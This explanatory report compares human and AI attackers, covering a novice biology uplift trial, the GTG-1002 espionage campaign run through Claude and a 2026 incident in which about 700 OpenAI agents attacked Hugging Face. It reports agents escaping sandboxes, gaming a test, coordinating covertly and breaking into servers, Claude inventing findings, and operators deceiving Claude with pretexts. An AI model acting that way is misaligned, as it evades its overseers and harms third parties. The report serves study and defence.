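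The figure of 4 in a million is even less useful for violent groups. Taken literally, it means a terrorist group of 100 people would go about 2,400 years on average before its first leak. Government employees who object to a secret program can go to a journalist, and may have done nothing wrong themselves. Shared guilt and fear probably kept Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle quiet, but less disciplined groups may leak much more. Most importantly, Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders, who are often looking for violent groups. Yale University's *Terror Queues* (2026) instead models how undercover agents and informants detect plots.

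### How police find terrorist plots

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) examined how the authorities detected terrorist plots against the United States between 1999 and 2009. The authorities foiled 68 of the 86 plots studied, according to ExecutiveGov. Observations by law enforcement or the public brought more than 80 percent of the foiled plots to light. Intelligence reports provided the first clue in only 19 percent of cases, according to The American Prospect.

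Many of these clues came from ordinary contact with other people. Tips from the public and informants stopped about 40 percent of the plots, according to a summary on the blog Policing with Intelligence (2010). Police discovered almost one in five while investigating apparently unrelated crimes. A group that steals money or buys illegal weapons can therefore reveal its plot to officers who aren't looking for terrorists.

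*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) reached a similar conclusion about failed attacks on the United States. It found that the authorities usually stop a plot because they get very precise information about a particular group, not because a brilliant analyst connects subtle clues, as people often imagine. Most of this information comes from local and domestic security work rather than foreign spying. START (2017), a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, found that the authorities had wholly or partly foiled 82 percent of jihadist plots in the United States. Most of the foiled plots involved government surveillance or informants who joined at an early stage.

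These figures make plotting look harder than it may be for a capable group. Mother Jones' *The Informants* describes sting operations in which the government supplied the plot, the means and the opportunity. Some of the people arrested might never have planned an attack without this help, yet their cases count as foiled plots. The figures also leave out any plots that went unnoticed, as Aum's first biological attacks did in Japan.

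Still, the data help explain why adding people is dangerous for human attackers. A new recruit may be an informant, have a worried relative or commit a minor crime that draws police attention. Tan could avoid nearly all of these risks, because the known work took place online and the known helpers may not have been real people. Freund found the backdoor by examining the software, with no known tip from an accomplice. Defenders would probably have to rely on similar technical evidence against an AI system that recruited nobody.

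## The 2025 laboratory trial: what AI help added to novices' competence

Jia Tan could carry out the whole attack on XZ Utils from a keyboard. A biological attack also takes skilled work by hand, which Aum Shinrikyo's members did badly. One worry is that AI could give this skill to people who have never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 novices. Those with AI help tended to get further through the work, but were no more likely to finish it than those without.

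### How the trial worked

Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet but no AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading large language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group.

The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

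The participants' tasks stood in for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that gene therapy researchers use. Two other tasks tested measuring skills. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

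Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI help seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 6 percent of the time, which just misses the usual 5 percent standard. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and met the standard. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

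Counting only people who finish a task misses those who nearly do, so Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each of the steps except the last step of the DNA task. This is the best evidence in the trial that AI helped, although someone who gets further and then fails still has no virus.

### What the results rule out

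So few people finished that the main result is very imprecise. The researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave narrower estimates. In the table, each ratio is the success rate with AI help divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no difference.

| What the ratio measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
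| Completing the core tasks, from the later model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Success at a typical task of this kind, from the later model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first interval gives the range of true effects reasonably consistent with the observed result. If 6.6 percent of novices would finish without AI, the share finishing with AI help could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 percent to about 17 percent. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that AI had no effect.

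The estimate of 1.42 is for a typical task, including similar tasks that nobody in the trial attempted. Its interval ranges from AI help making success about a quarter less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely, and includes no effect. Under the model, there is an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at least a little, and about a 2.5 percent probability that it multiplies success by more than 2.62.

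This is strong evidence against the idea that the chatbots of mid-2025 made an average novice ten times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task. It doesn't rule out a much larger benefit for a few unusual people, who may matter most if a single attacker is enough. Hong and colleagues looked for types of participant who gained more than others and found none, but only the cell-growing task had enough successes for them to check.

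The model's estimate is that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by only 1.32, whereas multiplying the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the AI group did no better at finishing the DNA task, and anyone who failed that task failed the whole sequence.

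### Knowing, noticing and doing

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separates three barriers that future AI systems might lower: finding a dangerous virus, learning the laboratory skills to make it, and planning the attack without being caught. The trial tested only laboratory skills, which include knowing what to do, noticing errors and doing the work by hand.

AI advice helped participants most with knowing what to do. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and more of the AI group started each task. The models were much worse at the DNA task, where they often made mistakes in analyzing genetic sequences and recommending particular materials. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

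Those wrong requests suggest that AI gave novices little help with noticing errors, though the trial didn't measure this directly. Hong and colleagues think novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or to ask the right follow-up question. In many of the written tests on which language models do well, experts write the questions and describe the problem in technical terms, but in the laboratory a novice first has to notice that there is a problem. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think the models were less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

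It is harder to say whether AI improved people's hands-on work. Growing cells requires keeping them free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy. The AI group did better, but perhaps only because its members had clearer instructions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models couldn't see their work.

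More than half of the internet group also learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers expected. Danzig blamed part of Aum's failure on its lack of hands-on skill in growing bacteria. Growing human cells is a different problem, but the trial suggests that some tacit skills are easier to learn than experts assume, at least in a good laboratory where people can keep trying.

### Newer models and better-equipped attackers

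The trial made some things easier for its participants than for a real attacker. It provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and it simplified some of the work. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project or hide from the police. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a novice could set up a laboratory or complete such a project alone.

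In other ways, a real attacker would have an easier task than the participants, who had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and were not allowed to study the subject at home. Someone working full time for a year would have more than ten times as long. The models used in the trial are also out of date. Most were available by June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. The researchers say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

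Developers' statements from 2026 are more worrying, especially about attackers who already have resources. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for helping to create new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

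A company's judgment about its own model is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but this judgment concerns a model about a year newer and a different sort of user. The two findings are compatible. A trained biologist can spot a bad answer, ask a better question and carry out good advice, so AI may add more to the abilities of a skilled team than to those of a beginner. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, an unofficial summary of the system card, mentions a planning exercise in which general biologists using Mythos 5 did better than teams of specialists. If that is accurate, AI can replace some specialist knowledge for people with general training. The exercise was on paper, so it doesn't show that they could have done the laboratory work.

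Anthropic is less sure about people with little training. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, the company thinks Mythos 5 can't substitute for human expertise in making such weapons, but finds it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use it to make them. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability, though it is somewhat uncertain about this too.

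These statements describe the models without their safeguards, but most customers get them with safeguards in place. The health-industry outlet HLTH (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, the public version, passes many biology and chemistry requests to an older model. An attacker would have to get around such safeguards, steal the model or find an equally capable one with weaker safeguards.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. The average American mass shooter has no special expertise, so a tool that works only for trained biologists would be useless to him. The same tool might have been very useful to a group like Aum, which lacked the right specialist. On the present evidence, such a group has more to gain from AI than a lone amateur.

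Many researchers expect the danger to grow soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that nearly all the AI experts it asked about their greatest fear named a deadly pathogen. It also describes a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities will cause a catastrophe by 2030. Such forecasts deserve some caution, because experts and experienced forecasters greatly overestimated how well both groups would do in the laboratory trial. They predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks, and they overestimated the AI group most.

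### How quickly terrorists adopt new technology

Even useful AI advice doesn't help a group that doesn't want to use it. CSIS describes most terrorist groups as technologically conservative, because a weapon that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Most groups have also shown little interest in biological weapons that could kill on a huge scale, and even the Islamic State has supporters it wouldn't want to infect.

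The main exceptions are cults and nihilists who want mass death for its own sake. They have no supporters to protect, and they come closest to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. So the habits of ordinary terrorist groups are a poor guide to the people who would be most dangerous with such a weapon.

Slow adoption may not last either. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda used social media so little. Three years later, the group was using it in earnest. Fishman used to run Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now has a commercial interest in AI safety, which he discloses. He thinks AI will matter a good deal because it will make mediocre attackers competent, and he expects small groups to use it for targeted attacks within a few years.

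CSIS cites an early example in which Indian investigators reportedly say that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive weapon. The case shows a willingness to use AI, but not how much the AI added to what he could have learned from videos. It also involves explosives, which terrorists have long used. A social media account or a chatbot is easy to try, whereas a biological weapon still requires a laboratory and people who can work in it.

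### A misaligned AI has no hands

A misaligned AI might know far more biology than any novice, but it would need people or machines to do the physical work, which a human attacker could attempt themselves.

RAND, an American research organization, examined this problem in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its researchers looked for ways that AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way to do it with nuclear weapons, but couldn't rule out the other two. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, lists four things an AI would need in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*:

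- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to support it

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. In the disease scenario, an AI would need either human help or "generally capable robotics", according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

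Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. To cause a terrible pandemic, an AI wouldn't have to track down the last isolated communities, which was the hardest part of RAND's disease scenario. But it would still need people or robots to make and release the pathogen. It would also risk its own survival, since RAND expects the infrastructure that AI relies on to shut down once enough people have died. An AI that wanted to achieve anything afterwards would therefore have a reason to wait until machines could replace its human maintainers, unlike a doomsday cultist who expects to die.

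Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control of the world could carry out its plans at leisure. That is a fair objection to treating the physical work as a permanent barrier, but it doesn't explain how the AI would take control while it still depended on people who could refuse to help or switch it off.

Until then, an AI could pay people, deceive them or threaten them. The trial gives a rough idea of how well this might work, because it measured what novices can do with an AI's advice. But its participants decided what to ask and when. An AI in charge could demand photographs at every stage and check the work itself, so the worker wouldn't have to notice every error. With enough money, it could also hire a trained technician instead of a novice. These advantages wouldn't help if the AI's instructions were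 wrong, as the models' instructions often were in the DNA task.

A misaligned AI would also lose some of its secrecy by recruiting people. A technician who knew the purpose of the work might go to the police. A cover story would make that less likely, but the technician, like Aum's ordinary members, might then not realize which mistakes mattered. The AI could split the work among several people so that none of them saw the whole plan, but it would then have to arrange payments and deliveries between them, each of which could leave a record.

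Robots might eventually remove the need for human helpers. In a paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". RAND has also run an exercise in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. Both concern hypothetical scenarios, and a robot that can walk around a warehouse may be useless for delicate laboratory work.

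Automated laboratories could matter sooner, because they only need to do a narrow range of tasks well. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not hold for AI systems connected to tools that automate laboratory work. Such tools could let a human attacker skip months of practice, and let a misaligned AI work without paid or deceived people who might expose it.

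## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign: human attackers running AI agents

Attackers can already hand most of the work of breaking into computers to AI agents, because it doesn't require a laboratory. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group doing this with Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

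Anthropic believes the GTG-1002 campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention. People still chose the aim and the targets, so GTG-1002 was an AI-assisted human attacker.

### How people and Claude divided the work

An operator began by entering a target. Groups of Claude instances then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in, and copied and sorted data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. People made the decisions at a few points:

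- choosing the target
- approving the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them
- authorizing the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network
- deciding which data to take and keep

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours working on a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. If each 4-hour job took 10 minutes of the operator's time, one person could in principle run about two dozen jobs at once.

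These figures leave out the hardest part of the work, which was building the software framework that gave Claude its tasks, connected it to hacking tools and tracked progress. People had to do this before the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, discussed this work in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Most of the tools were free and already existed, so the effort went into making them work together. Since the group could reuse the framework, the average effort per target fell as it attacked more targets.

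The operators also had to deceive Claude, because Anthropic trains it to refuse such work. They pretended to be employees of security companies testing their clients' defenses, and the framework split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Like many of Aum Shinrikyo's ordinary members, the Claude instances worked for a plot they didn't know about. By contrast, copies of a misaligned AI that shared an aim wouldn't have to hide it from each other.

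### Speed, scale and a smaller staff

At its busiest, the campaign sent Claude several requests per second, far more than people could type. Claude worked on several targets at once and kept separate records for each, so it could resume after a break without anyone reconstructing what it had done.

Klein thinks the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, which roughly agrees with Anthropic's estimate of the human share. If people have to do a share h of the work, and AI can do the rest as well as they could, the same staff can do 1/h times as much. A human share of 20 percent allows five times as much work, 10 percent allows ten times, and 1 percent would allow a hundred times. Removing the last few human tasks could therefore increase output more than all the automation before it.

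A smaller staff also means fewer people who might leak, but that probably mattered little here. Even at David Robert Grimes's highest estimate of the leak rate, a team of ten has only about a 0.2 percent chance of a leak in a year. GTG-1002 also seems to have passed its access to other teams after the first break-ins, so the whole operation involved more people than the operators running Claude. Criminals may gain more secrecy from a smaller staff, because an accomplice who has been arrested or cheated has a reason to talk.

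Claude wrote detailed records of the attacks, which made these handovers easier. But records can also expose a group, as Shapiro argues about terrorists, and an outside company's AI model wrote these. The operators' working hours were also visible, and according to CyberScoop they mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein counts this as minor evidence of who they were, and gives more weight to similarities with earlier Chinese state-sponsored hacking and to a list of targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security.

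Claude's mistakes limited what the group gained. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such mistakes are easier to catch than Aum's were, because a program can test almost at once whether a password works.

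### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Nearly everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells the model involved and recommends AI for defending against such attacks. Its report included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others recognize the same attacker, such as the addresses of the attacker's computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, points out that without them, other organizations couldn't tell whether they were victims too. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

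The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that existing defenses could detect the techniques. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others under private agreements, but didn't want to release them publicly. Sharing them privately may have helped those organizations protect themselves, but it doesn't let independent researchers check the claims.

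Beaumont's point about old techniques is consistent with the claims of Anthropic, which also says the tools were ordinary. The more important question is how much labor Claude saved. Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency, said outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary software could have done. She also wanted to know how often people had to intervene. Without that information, the estimate of 80 to 90 percent rests on the company's own reading of its logs. Some coverage also made the campaign sound more successful than Anthropic did. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organizations, which is the number Anthropic says the group targeted.

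Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators of compromise for several later operations. These make the company's later claims easier to test, but they don't help anyone check its account of GTG-1002.

### The AI provider can watch and ban attackers

GTG-1002 relied on Claude, so Anthropic could see what the group was asking it to do. After noticing the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organizations. Some break-ins had already succeeded by then, so the monitoring limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

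Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that the choice of Claude astonished her, because a Chinese state group could have used a private model. She suspects the hackers wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. But they may have thought Claude was the best tool available and accepted the risk of being seen.

Providers catch many less prominent attackers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. A provider may also see an attacker's internal documents. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian propaganda campaign in Latin America whose operators used ChatGPT. The campaign used a fake think tank whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, the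 operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports that mentioned the think tank. They also asked it to find events they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. Like Asahara's managers, they were misleading their superiors, but they used AI to do it.

Attackers have two main ways around a watchful provider. One is to steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a company's model at the customer's expense. Anthropic describes a hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, so their activity was mixed in with that of the keys' real owners. The owners also pay for the attack. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon found a campaign that used stolen keys to run AI models that searched for more keys. Heavy use can expose the theft, though. Help Net Security's *Google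 finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a group of hijacked computers that made millions of requests with stolen credentials, which were revoked after about a day.

Attackers can also use a model with weaker safeguards. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns of ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents through an intrusion and works with many models. Attackers using it mostly chose Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that showed no sign of refusing when the user described the work as security testing. Attackers who run a downloaded model avoid a provider's monitoring altogether.

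The published cases therefore overrepresent attackers who used a closely watched model and got caught. If one company bans human attackers, they can switch to another company's model, which a misaligned AI can't do. To escape its developer's monitoring, the AI would have to evade it while running on the developer's systems or get a copy of its own weights out.

### AI-run attacks in 2026

Anthropic says that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigates. Its report covers operations that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026:

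- The hacktivist, a French speaker whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, apparently alone.
- A group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations. Some of their agents went on collecting information and looking for software flaws while the operators were away.
- A Russian espionage group had agents monitor whether security products could detect its malicious software, and automatically rebuild the software when they did.
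- A criminal suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters group broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work.

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but a year later anyone could download one such as ARTEX, which appeared in July 2026. The FBI says ARTEX needs very little human involvement once the user sets an objective. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies and a paid version remain available. By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

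Attackers who target many systems don't always break into many of them. In October a Chinese-aligned group used ARTEX against customers of ConnectWise, a software company. The FBI said in its alert that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer systems, but the version of the alert in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 systems that the group had compromised. The table compares this attack with three others, using figures from Anthropic and iAfrica.

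| Attacker | Organizations or systems targeted | Break-ins identified |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | About 30 | A handful |
| GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist (2026) | 42 | At least 14 |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group using ARTEX (2026) | More than 200 | At least 9 |
| Attackers of ConnectWise customers (2026) | More than 2,250 | At least 162 |

The figures for Vapor Panda are uncertain, since The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breaches in 11 days. All the counts of break-ins are also minimums. If the counts are roughly right, the two attacks with ARTEX succeeded against fewer than one target in ten. That rate may be enough for a thief, who can expect ten break-ins from 200 targets with a 5 percent chance against each. It is much less useful to an attacker who must get into one particular well-defended system.

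Most of these attackers are much less patient than Jia Tan was. Google's threat analysts say that agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", according to Help Net Security. The FBI says ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, but warns that the attack may be over before defenders can respond. The Russian group's self-repairing software suggests that AI can also help attackers stay hidden if they put in the effort.

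### How much the human share has shrunk

In several operations, people have given up decisions that GTG-1002's operators kept. CyberInsider describes an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026 in which agents searched for weaknesses and stole passwords without continuous human input, fixing errors as they went. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that its analysts had found a server running a more autonomous system called exploit_agent. It studied newly released security fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and then wrote and launched attacks without the human approval that GTG-1002's attacks required.

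In a passage quoted in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), Google says that attackers had fully automated finding and exploiting flaws. Otto goes further and writes that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion. But somebody still had to set up the system and give it access to AI models, and a note in its files called it a pilot. Judging by the victims, the operator was probably also interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google could study the system because the operator made the ordinary human mistake of leaving the server exposed.

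Some attackers have also automated the checking that took up GTG-1002's time. In one criminal operation that Anthropic describes, the framework tested whether each reported way in worked before adding it to the results. The hacktivist had agents vet findings from different models. False results are still common, though. After two security fixes came out on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs that didn't work appeared online, and Otto says AI probably wrote most of them.

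So people now do less of the building, approving and checking, at least in the most automated operations. Nobody has published an estimate for 2026 comparable to Anthropic's 10 to 20 percent, so we can't say how far the total has fallen. Anthropic finds that people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. It also says several of the most serious break-ins in its report came from operations where a person directed every step, so less human involvement doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

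Human attackers who remain involved can still be caught. iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven people who had attacked more than 90 organizations, mostly using ARTEX, and stolen about 8.2 million records.

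## The Hugging Face attack: 700 AI agents acting together

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on it. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, whereas people chose the AI agents' targets in the GTG-1002 campaign. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization.

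The agents were misaligned but not rogue, because they weren't trying to cause large-scale harm or seize power. The incident is mainly evidence of how well many instances of one model can work together.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behavior. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove non-public information from their report.

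The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, most of them far too long for a person to read in the time available. So they gave most of the reading to other AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them, but couldn't rule it out. Many of their counts are therefore approximate.

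### How the agents found one another

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret piece of data known as a flag. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on July 7 and 8, some with large enough budgets to run for days. It put each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept it away from the internet and the other agents. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work.

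Some of the tasks were impossible because the program's flaw gave an attacker no way to reach the flag. The test's creators did not intend this, but they estimate that it affects 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent stuck on an impossible task could pass only by finding another way.

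All the agents could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software. OpenAI's agents had been misusing it since the spring. On May 12 an agent in training couldn't find a file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. The next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the service, and on July 4 their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt it on July 6, which erased the messages, but within two days agents had found a new way to leave messages there.

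Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task started the main message board to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the agents in the test never joined them. OpenAI hasn't published exactly how many it launched, but if there were at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent used the board. Most of those that did had already started looking for a way around the rules.

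### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they had calculated. Some may eventually have done so, but the investigators didn't look closely at what agents submitted.

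The board's main project was therefore to fool a check that didn't exist. Hugging Face stores records of earlier AI runs on similar tests, and agents hoped the records would reveal how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI agent classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. Many gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
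|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Replacing the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators think about 60 percent of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 percent were mainly trying to find solutions or records, but they didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on stealing solutions. Either way, the agents were trying to pass the test, and neither report describes any agent whose goal was to damage Hugging Face.

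### The attack

On July 9, agents got around OpenAI's controls and took over a publicly accessible computing environment that someone had rented from Modal, a cloud company. This environment gave them easier access to the internet and later became their base for the attack. The next morning, an agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

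Early on July 11, the same agent extracted confidential information from a Hugging Face server, including credentials for the company's own systems. Other agents reproduced the method, and within hours hundreds had stopped their other work to join in. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In less than 13 hours the agents went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines. By the end they had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

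Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these actions took place on July 11, about twice as many as on any other day. These figures measure how busy the agents were, not how well they did. OpenAI mentions various other break-in attempts that failed.

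The attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board, including the attack's most important coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think something outside the agents' control probably ended their runs.

### Leaders, successors and volunteers

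The agents soon divided the work among themselves. About ten hours after the board began, its founder heard from a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The successor then gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Many agents also passed parts of their work on to others. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor.

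Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, so the group didn't depend on a single leader. Work could also outlast the agents that did it. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code left in Artifactory and used them to become administrators again. Shutting down every agent that knows a secret is therefore not enough if later agents can still find it in storage.

Attackers were easy to recruit. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined, although some took part only briefly. Unlike Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle, the agents didn't need shared guilt or fear to take part. But they had already chosen to join a forbidden project, so we can infer little from the 90 percent figure about how a random instance of the model would respond to an invitation.

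Agents also took risks for the group. Some experiments could crash an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, and the successor assigned recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One volunteer tried to restart its own system, in case this helped the others. It never reported back, and within minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

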